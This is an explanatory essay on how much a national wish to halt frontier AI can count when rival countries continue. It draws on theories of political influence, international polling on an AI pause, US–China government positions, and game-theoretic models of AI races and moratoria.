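# Whose wish counts when one country wants to halt AI and others do not

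## What does it mean to have influence over whether AI is halted?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build these systems, while people almost everywhere use them or are affected by them. Some of those people want development to stop. When they are a majority in one country and other countries intend to continue, it is hard to say how much their wish can count. The difficulty is partly factual, because nobody knows exactly how foreign governments and companies would respond. It is also conceptual, because the same wish can count for a great deal by one measure of influence and almost nothing by another.

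Suppose countries A, B and C each have companies that train frontier AI. In A, seven voters in ten want frontier development to stop. Their government agrees, parliament passes a law, and within the year A's companies shut down their training runs. Companies in B and C continue theirs. Two years later, the best AI system in the world belongs to a company in B and is about as good as it would have been without A's law. The people of A plainly had influence over their own country's AI industry, but they don't seem to have had influence over AI itself.

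### What a halt can stop

People who call for a halt to AI may want to stop the training of more capable systems, new uses of AI, existing uses, or some combination of these. One country acting alone can stop some of these much more effectively than others.

Frontier training needs a large data centre, which sits in one place and has an owner whom a court can fine. A government can therefore stop training on its own territory fairly reliably, though the company may move the work abroad. The same law cannot stop training in B. A capable state is one in which frontier development could continue even if every other state stopped. A government's law would end frontier training everywhere only if its state were the only capable one, and the example has three. Most countries host no frontier developer, so a ban on training there would not stop any frontier training.

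A government can halt particular uses of AI, such as those in hospitals and courts, by regulating the institutions that use it, and it makes little difference where the software comes from. A country without a single AI company can do this as well as A can. Withdrawing AI already in use is harder because firms have rearranged their work around it, and because some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which lets anyone with a copy run the model on a private machine. A government could remove AI from the tax office by decree, but removing it from every laptop would take a degree of policing that many of the people who voted for the halt might not accept.

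Even a country that perfectly bans AI use at home is still exposed to its use abroad. A's exporters would still compete with automated firms in B, and A's computer networks would still face attacks from people in C who have better AI than A's defenders. Acting alone, A can therefore bring about each kind of halt more or less completely within its own borders, but it can't bring about any of them worldwide.

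### Influence, success and luck

Influence here means how much an outcome would change if a given group's preferences changed. Economists who study voting have developed ways to measure it. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that the same player could have brought about instead, and measure the player's power by the difference. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) applies this approach to preferences. It replaces one member's ranking of the options with a random ranking and checks whether the committee's choice changes. A score of 0.25 means that a quarter of such replacements would change the result.

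The test for A is what would have happened if the seven in ten had wanted development to continue and everybody else's wishes had stayed the same. If A's government follows its voters, there would be no law and A's companies would still be training AI, so A's people have a great deal of influence over what happens in A. But suppose A's government decided on the halt because its security services advised it, and would have done so whatever the voters thought. An observer would see the same majority in the polls and the same idle data centres, but the voters would have no influence over the halt. They would still have success, which means getting the outcome one wants, whether or not one's wish had anything to do with it.

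The political philosopher Brian Barry drew this contrast in a 1980 article, "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that B and C will give up frontier training anyway because it has become too expensive, and A's pleading raises the chance to 95 per cent. A's luck is then 90 per cent, and its decisiveness is the 5 percentage points that pleading added.

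Lukes and Haglund illustrate the difference between luck and power with countries. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Napel and Widgrén describe a gang of boys who decide each afternoon what to do by majority vote on the leader's proposal. The leader's little brother has no vote, but because the brothers have similar tastes, he gets his wish more often than some boys who do. Measuring each boy's power by how close the outcome was to his wishes would therefore overstate the little brother's power. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. A country with no frontier developer, whose people want no frontier training on their soil, gets what it wants every year, but there would still be no such training for some time even if its people came to want it. *Individual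 Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) brings this distinction into the technical literature on AI, requiring a measure of power to track "steering, not luck".

Barry also distinguished power from decisiveness. Decisiveness depends on what other actors happen to want, while an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If B and C are wavering, A's example may sway them, making A decisive over the whole world's AI. If they harden their positions the next month, A is no longer decisive, even though its wealth and army haven't changed. Influence in the sense above is like decisiveness because it takes the others' current wishes as given. Averaging A's influence over the many things the others might have wanted gives a measure closer to Barry's idea of power. Napel and Widgrén use roughly this method to get from a player's effect on one decision to its expected effect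 on future decisions.

Lukes and Haglund distrust the whole idea of luck. They are responding to Keith Dowding, who built on Barry to argue that some groups are "systematically lucky". Capitalists, for instance, get what they want without acting, because politicians facing re-election will not attempt a socialist economy. Lukes and Haglund reply that when events match a group's interests year after year, the match is no accident. Politicians treat business gently because they know what business would do otherwise. The same can happen between states. Suppose B slows its AI programme because it expects A to retaliate. A's people have done nothing, so they look merely lucky under a definition of influence that requires trying. A definition based on what would happen if people's wants were different, whether or not they act on them, handles this case better, because if A's people had been indifferent,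 B would have had nothing to fear and would not have slowed.

A harder objection to answer is that power or resignation can shape what people want. If a country's people stop wanting a halt because they think it is impossible, the outcome will match their wishes when AI development continues. Comparing outcomes under different preferences does not show how people formed the preferences they have.

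### Whose preferences, and which outcome

The definition of influence doesn't specify whose preferences change or which outcome to consider. A national wish is what most people in one country want, as distinct from what their government does. For such a wish, the preferences can be those of that country's people or of people in all countries, and the outcome can be what happens to AI in that country or worldwide, which gives four combinations.

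| | Outcome: AI inside one country | Outcome: AI in the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| **That country's people change their minds** | Voters in A come to favour development. Parliament repeals the law, and A's companies resume training. | Voters in A come to favour development. B and C were training all along, and the world's best systems improve at much the same pace. |
| **People in all countries change their minds together** | People everywhere turn against AI in hospitals. A country that rents its medical AI from B loses the service when B shuts it down. | People in A, B and C all come to want a halt, their governments obey, and frontier training ends. |

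The left column contains within-borders measures, and the right column contains global-outcome measures. The bottom row measures joint influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the preferences of several or all countries changed together.

The cells can give very different readings of the same world. Suppose the outcome is whether anyone anywhere is still training frontier AI, and A has stopped but B and C have not. If any one country's people change their minds, training still continues in at least one other country. No country has influence over the outcome by itself, although B and C together could stop training. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) treats cases like this as a flaw in any measure that equates power with being decisive, since no single voter could have changed the result of a three-to-nil vote. Anyone who looked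 only at the top right-hand cell would have to conclude that nobody's wishes have much to do with whether AI training continues.

A worldwide halt also requires every capable state to stop, so any one of them can prevent it by doing nothing new. Once A and B have both stopped, C's people alone decide whether the halt is worldwide, and if they prefer to continue, they need only let their companies carry on. Lukes and Haglund make the general point with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where the United States under George W. Bush showed its power by declining to ratify it.

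The bottom row poses its own difficulty because nobody decides on behalf of the whole world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity, unlike a state or a firm, has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and countless institutions. Even if everyone's preferences changed at once, no existing institution would register the change and act on it. A global collective preference (what the world's people want taken together) also needs a stated rule for combining individual preferences, because counting people and counting countries could easily give opposite answers about a halt.

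### The fear of gradual disempowerment

Much of the interest in measuring this kind of influence comes from writing on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their hold on society by small steps, without any machine seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the idea. It asks why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but the larger part may be that these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse. The paper points to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and answer less to their citizens. If AI comes to do the work and generate the tax, a government could go on holding elections with less and less reason to act on the results. People would end up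 disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Whether a popular wish to halt AI has any effect is a direct test of whether this has begun, and on this argument such a wish becomes less likely to have an effect the longer AI spreads.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that humans create. For politics, they propose tracking the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether people can understand it), the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. They would also watch for power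 passing from one domain to another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying.

Most of these indicators record who does the work, which is different from who has influence. AI could draft a law that follows voters' wishes exactly, and human legislators have often ignored those wishes. Only the indicator about democratic mechanisms comes close to measuring what would happen if people wanted something else, and it has no accompanying method. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and where the tipping points lie. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone.

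It is also unsettled which column of the table to use. GDP shares and statute books are national measures, while the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear is "global and permanent". A country that kept AI out of its economy and its ministries would look healthy on nearly every indicator. Yet they warn that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the loss at the scale of the world, as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and prosperous after such a loss, which in Barry's terms would make them lucky.

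Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as near-static onlookers and leave little room for collective action and conflict, although disruptive technology has met organised resistance at least since the Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812. He also faults the scenarios for assuming that AI will be rolled out fairly uniformly across countries with very different institutions. A halt by one country would be a form of organised resistance and would make the rollout uneven. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that people will lose their influence as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but it does not provide a way to measure how much they will keep.

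## Do people and governments in different countries want a halt?

Most pollsters ask people about their hopes and worries about AI, but in September 2026 Politico paid Public First, a London research firm, to ask about pausing it. Between 13 and 15 September, the firm polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Молотов (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, reports that between 45.1 and 50.8 per cent, depending on the country, agreed that AI is already advanced enough and that its further development should be paused. Between 30.6 and 39.8 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue because they expected it to benefit humanity.

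More people favoured pausing than continuing in all six countries, since the lowest figure for pausing is higher than the highest figure for continuing. But with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, even 50.8 per cent is not a secure majority, and 45.1 per cent is clearly short of one. Public First therefore found no clear national wish in either direction.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that 48 per cent of 2,064 American adults surveyed online favoured a pause, 31 per cent favoured continuing and 22 per cent didn't know. Among those who chose a side, the pause led by about three to two. People who had voted Democratic in 2024 favoured it by 58 to 28, and those who had voted Republican by only 44 to 40, which is close to an even split given the larger margin of error for part of a sample. Only 13 per cent of the Democratic voters and 16 per cent of the Republican voters didn't know,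 so the share must have been much higher among people who had voted for neither party.

The question covered only a halt to the development of more capable systems, not AI already in use. It also combined two claims, so someone who thinks that AI is still not very good but that improving it is dangerous would struggle to answer. As Молотов reports it, the choice did not specify how long the pause would last or who would have to observe it. Canadians who agreed were probably thinking mainly of foreign companies, because few frontier AI companies are Canadian.

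The timing of the survey may also have affected the answers. Public First began its interviews the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slower pace. At the time, current and former Anthropic employees were also warning in the press that AI could kill everybody. Between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country rated the destruction of humanity by AI as at least a moderate risk, and on average 12 per cent thought it almost certain. Asking the same question again in a month with less news of this kind could help show whether the timing mattered.

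Even so, some people who saw a danger did not support a pause. In the United States, 63 per cent of those polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them were undecided, while others may have thought the benefits worth the danger or expected another country to carry on regardless.

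AI also competes with other worries. In June 2026 GZERO Media (2026) reported on an earlier Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, though almost two thirds of respondents left it off their lists. (Public First has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group.)

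### Hope and worry in 37 countries

Two much wider surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out in the same month as the Politico poll. Neither has a published result about a halt, and their findings at first seem to contradict each other. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that Gallup, an American polling company, found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of its countries. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

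Gallup and Pew surveyed different sets of countries, and only Gallup covered China. But both covered Singapore, Nigeria and the United States, so geography cannot fully explain why their results differ. Most of the rest of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Gallup asked separate yes-or-no questions about feelings and counted people as positive if they felt curious, happy or excited. On average 72 per cent did, while 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry. The two figures total more than 100 per cent, so many people must have been in both groups. Pew made people choose between being more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median across countries was 37 per cent for "more concerned" and 41 per cent for "equally both".

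Gallup considered a forced choice and dropped it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, who resisted having to say whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Under Gallup's final questions she would be recorded as both, while under Pew's she would have to choose one or say the two were equal. Both approaches are reasonable, but someone who is curious about AI and also frightened of it counts towards optimism in Gallup's survey and may well count towards concern in Pew's.

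The surveys' funding is another reason for caution. Gallup runs its survey in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products, while Pew is a non-profit research organisation funded mainly by a charitable trust. Nothing suggests that Microsoft distorted the results, and Gallup has openly explained how it wrote the questions. However, classing curiosity as a positive feeling makes attitudes to AI look more favourable.

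The surveys with Chinese respondents agree at least that people in China are far happier about AI than Americans are. Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of Gallup's Chinese respondents gave positive answers about AI's effect both on people in their country and on their own daily lives. Cave reports that 36 per cent of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica reports that 36 per cent answered negatively. One of the two must have misread the figure, but both place the United States among the most pessimistic countries. The market research company Ipsos found a similar gap in its annual AI Monitor for 2026, where 85 per cent in China and 38 per cent in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

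These figures don't show that people oppose a halt. The pause option in Public First's question is based on the premise that AI is already good enough, and a person in Shanghai who is delighted with a chatbot could easily agree with that. People who are excited about AI may also be uneasy about it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and often felt by the same people. According to *Public Opinion*, a chapter in the yearly AI review by Stanford University's HAI institute, the global share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, and the share whom those products made nervous rose to 52 per cent.

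Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Cave that people in the "worried West" tend to think AI may be good for the individual but is less likely to be good for the nation. Somebody with that view could use AI every day and still vote to stop its development. In the United States, 68 per cent of daily AI users told Gallup that they were worried about it.

### Who answers, and who has no opinion to give

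Surveys of this kind also leave people out, especially in poor countries. Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI about their attitudes to it. In Malawi, Crónica reports, that was 12 per cent of adults. With about 1,000 interviews, the results on attitudes there come from about 120 people, which gives a margin of error of at least about nine percentage points. The views of the other 88 per cent were not recorded, though a halt or its absence might change their lives as much as anyone's.

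Singh, in *India less worried about AI job losses than richer nations, data shows*, reports Pew's finding that 39 per cent of Indian adults had heard or read nothing about AI and 35 per cent were unsure how it would affect jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), the median share who had heard nothing about AI was 28 per cent across 18 middle-income countries and 9 per cent across 18 high-income ones. So worry is lower in poorer countries partly because more people there have not formed a view, which is different from approving of AI. Pew finished its interviews outside the United States in May, before the alarms of the summer.

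Ipsos finds most of its respondents online. In countries where many people seldom use the internet, this produces a sample with too many people who live in cities, have degrees and already use AI. Cave notes that in almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users of AI were the least anxious about it. An online sample in a poorer country will therefore probably make the public look more enthusiastic than it is. This is unlikely to fully explain China's result, because Gallup's figure is as high as Ipsos's. But no sampling method can show how freely people in China feel able to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

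Many people in rich countries also lack firm opinions about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports on a survey in nine countries. Between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know when asked about AI's merits. This suggests that some of the Germans and French who chose a pause in the Politico poll, which offered two prewritten statements, had no firm view and might have chosen differently on another day.

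### Adding the answers up

All six countries in Politico's sample leaned towards a pause, but they are too small a part of the world to show that it leans the same way. The United States has roughly 345 million people, Germany 84 million, Britain and France just under 70 million each, Spain 48 million and Canada a little over 40 million. Together they have about 650 million people, or 8 per cent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. They make up six of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 3 per cent.

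The global collective preference also depends on whether one counts people or countries. Pew asked people in both the United States and India about AI's effect on jobs. About seven in ten Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 29 per cent of Indians. If each country counts once, the average for the two is about 50 per cent. If each person counts once, it falls to about 37 per cent, because India's 1.46 billion people outnumber Americans by more than four to one. The "global" figures in these surveys mostly count each country once, so a median gives Greece as much weight as India.

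The same calculation can be made for the pause. If the poll's percentages hold for the whole population of each of the six countries, children included, the pause side leads by between 75 and 121 million people. The range comes from combining the American figures with the highest and lowest shares reported anywhere in the poll. China and India together have about 2.87 billion people. If they favoured continuing by only five points, say 45 to 40, the continuing side would lead there by more than 140 million people, enough to reverse the result for the eight countries together. Counted by states, the eight would still favour a pause by six to two, with China and India both for continuing. If only the United States and China counted, because most frontier AI comes from them, the result would be a tie.

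Nobody knows whether people in China and India would support a halt to AI. No survey published by early October 2026 appears to have asked Americans, Chinese and Indians the same question about one. Public First's September poll covered neither China nor India, while its June survey and Pew's survey covered India but not China. Gallup and Ipsos did survey people in China, but they asked about feelings toward AI and its effects, not about a halt. This gap matters more than it would for most topics because China is one of the countries on which a worldwide halt would chiefly depend.

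### Wishes that depend on what others do

Even a perfect worldwide sample would not be enough if pollsters kept asking the same question, because many people's answers may depend on what other countries do. A conditional wish is a wish to halt only if certain other countries halt too. When a pollster asks someone with such a wish whether development should pause, the answer depends on whether that person imagines those countries stopping or carrying on.

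Here is an invented country in which people fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of people | If the rival carries on | If the rival halts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a halt in any case | 30% | Halt | Halt |
| Have a conditional wish | 35% | Continue | Halt |
| Want development in any case | 35% | Continue | Continue |

Suppose that in each of two rival countries, 30 per cent of people favour halting AI alone, 70 per cent oppose it, and 65 per cent favour halting together with the rival. If pollsters asked only about halting alone, newspapers in both countries could truthfully report that the public opposes stopping, even though most people in each would accept a joint halt. In a case like this, a change in one country's wishes might achieve nothing, but the two publics together could have a large influence.

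To find out whether the world's people want a worldwide halt, a pollster therefore has to ask about one, rather than add up answers about national halts. The two countries' answers to the first question add up to a clear no, but that question is about national halts.

The conditions people set for a halt can be more complicated than this. An American's condition may concern only China, while an Indian may want both the United States and China to stop before India's own developers do. Conditions can also form chains. Suppose country A's people would halt if B and C did, B's people would halt if A did, and C's people would never halt. A then carries on because of C, and B carries on because of A, even though B's people set no condition about C. People may also differ over what satisfies a condition. Some would accept a promise from the other government, while others would want inspectors in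 the data centres first.

Some people want a halt regardless of what other countries do. Crónica notes that more and more American communities object to the resources that data centres consume. A person who objects to a nearby data centre wants it stopped whatever happens in China. The same goes for someone who believes that AI should not decide court cases. Wishes to halt the use of AI at home are probably conditional on other countries less often than wishes to halt training, since a country gets most of the effect of halting domestic use by itself, but a business that competes abroad could still want other countries to halt too.

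A pollster could ask the same people two questions, one about a halt in their country alone and one about a halt that the main rivals also observed. The difference between the two results would show how many people want a halt only if the rivals join it. American pollsters have come close to this design but have not quite used it.

### What Americans choose when speed and rivals are in the question

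Pollsters have asked Americans more questions about the race with China than they have asked the public in any other country with leading AI companies. Americans generally choose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll of registered voters for Fox News, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. This question is one of the few that name China as the rival. However, few people would object to "careful" development, and a country could develop AI carefully and still intend to stay ahead.

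Gallup posed a slightly harder trade-off in a survey published in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. The figure was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans and independents. Given its aim, the group had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the question didn't cover a halt or mention that a rival might catch up.

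The poll showing the highest support for a halt was run by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter demanded a six-month pause. It polled Americans in October 2025, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists the results. They show that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe. Some 17 per cent thought that expert-level AI should never be developed, 40 per cent wanted it halted until proven controllable and safe, and 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. Public First's figure of 48 per cent, eleven months later, is 16 points lower, but this is poor evidence that support has fallen, because the questions differed. The Institute's pause would end when AI is proven safe, which makes it easy to accept, while Public First presented its pause as the alternative to a statement about benefits to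 humanity.

Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives people are offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours government regulation of AI and commissions its own polls, found in June 2026 that voters preferred safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21 per cent. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's result, because people who want AI checked before its release will choose a pause if that is the most cautious option available, but most prefer checks without a pause when they can have them. The 21 per cent who preferred a ban are close to the 17 per cent who had said that expert-level AI should never exist, so roughly this share of people may want a permanent stop. Social Europe reports the same preference for rules over bans in its nine countries.

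The newest American evidence is a poll on the pace of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Its panel is probability-based, so it is more likely to represent the country than a panel of online volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was too quick. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but the parties differed more on whether competition with other countries should be a priority.

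That division is the best available hint about whether Americans would want a halt only if other countries halted too, and an earlier poll points the same way. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently, and 51 per cent chose coordination against 49 per cent. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Voters who want a halt only if others join, but who reject coordination, are unlikely to see that condition met. But "act independently" covers both voters who would regulate whatever China does and voters who oppose foreign interference with American companies, and these two groups would vote opposite ways on a halt.

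In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how important it is for the United States to lead in AI development and whether it or China is more advanced. Such questions measure how much people value the lead, but a person can value it highly and still welcome a joint halt, which would keep the leading country ahead. In these polls, no Americans were asked both whether they would support a US halt if China continued and whether they would support one if China stopped too.

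### What governments have said since September 2026

Governments have been much less divided than their publics. Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. These measures would slow training, which is much less than halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that the time had come to pace development, according to The Blaze. President Trump disagreed, and by 14 September he had rejected new guardrails, as Axios reported that month in "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs". He had also rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), arguing that America should lead the race. China's Foreign Ministry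 rejected Amodei's call too.

When one government refuses to halt, people in the other country who want a halt only if both stop can more easily defend their own government's refusal. An American who would stop if China stopped can conclude from the ministry's answer that this condition is not met, and a Chinese citizen who would stop if the United States stopped can conclude the same from Trump's answer.

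After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). A day later, Beijing called the dialogue simply the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange is due by November. A channel for incidents is far from an agreement to stop training, but it gives each government somewhere to ask what the other would do in return.

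The United States government is further from public opinion on lesser measures than on a halt. Fewer than half of Americans chose a pause in the Politico poll, and voters preferred standards to a ban by three to one, so most voters agree with a president who refuses a ban. But his refusal of guardrails puts him at odds with the public, since 80 per cent wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. Only 31 per cent told AP-NORC that they approved of his handling of AI.

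There is no comparable test for China. The 93 per cent of its public who expect good things from AI were asked whether it would help them, not whether they support their government's refusal to slow down. Many of them could believe that AI will help them and still accept a halt to further training if the Americans accepted one too.

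## Why might a country that wants to halt AI keep going?

A government can agree with its voters that everyone should stop training more capable AI and still let its own companies continue. The results of stopping depend partly on what rival governments do, and a government may have to choose before it knows what they will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when these conditions are enough to keep countries training AI even though they all want to stop. Here, a halt means a halt to training.

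### Two games with the same best outcome

Suppose two countries can each halt or continue. The table gives invented scores for one of them in two games, with higher scores being better. The rival faces the same scores with the roles swapped.

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 6 | 6 |
| Only the rival halts | 7 | 5 |
| Both continue | 5 | 3 |
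| Only this country halts | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival halts, the country scores 7 by continuing and 6 by halting. If the rival continues, it scores 5 by continuing and 3 by halting. The rival can work this out too, so both continue and score 5, although both would prefer the 6 from halting together. If one country halts anyway, it loses two points and its rival gains two. Even a sincere promise from the rival wouldn't help, because a country that believed it would still score higher by breaking its own promise.

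In the trust game, also called the stag hunt, a country scores 6 by halting and 5 by continuing if its rival halts, but 1 by halting and 3 by continuing if its rival continues. The second name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a smaller animal alone. With these scores, halting has the higher average score if the chance that the rival will halt is above two thirds. At 80 per cent, halting averages 5 points and continuing 4.6. At 50 per cent, halting averages 3.5 and continuing 4. Halting is harder to justify with more rivals. If there are two, each independently 80 per cent likely to halt, the chance that both will is only 64 per cent. That is below two thirds, so a country that needs both to halt would continue.

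People who would halt AI if their rival did are playing a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody would want to halt on that condition, because each side would rather continue while the other stops.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the two games differ. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. In the report's model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The normal pace is the careful option, but it is milder than a halt. One of the two countries is certain to build AGI first, and if either has accelerated, both are harmed.

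The scores in the table follow from their formula if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of being first. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected prize from 6 to 8. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is 1, which is less than this gain of 2, and a trust game if the harm is 3. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway and accelerating improves its chance of being first.

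Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but being careful scores slightly better than accelerating in each round before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a given round, an advantage of about 0.11 points a round is enough to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50 per cent, the advantage must be a full point. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain when governments think AGI is close. A later RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, and the paper suggests that these could create conditions for cooperation.

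Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a trust game, or stag hunt. A state might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and because it cares above all about survival. But they argue that if those assumptions are right, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and the undermining of liberal democracy, so a state that wants to survive should prefer joint restraint. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also conclude that it is a stag hunt, but on the grounds that one country's use of an AI model needn't prevent another from using it. That is true of a chatbot but not of a military lead, which only one of two rivals can hold.

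### Where the model of a moratorium comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the basis for much of the later modelling, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. A team that chooses less safety therefore improves its chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. How much safety it gives up depends partly on "enmity", which is how much worse a rival's success would be for the team than its own.

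If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(number of teams × enmity), or zero when that figure is negative. μ is the range of possible capabilities, which reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Letting both teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk at full enmity from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

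Teams in this model cannot halt, and even one with a safety level of 1 takes every precaution but still tries to build the AI. At full enmity, a rival's success is also just as bad as a disaster, so that setting does not describe anyone who would much rather lose to a foreign power than see civilisation collapse.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and minus C if the race ends in catastrophe. Its score if the rival wins safely is 1 − W. The model uses five quantities:

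- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where it gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how unsure everyone is about what it would take to build superintelligence.
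- The safety level is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the constant 2.718. The appendix then derives how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. If R is the rival's chance of winning when both pause, the two thresholds are:

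- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × R − 1

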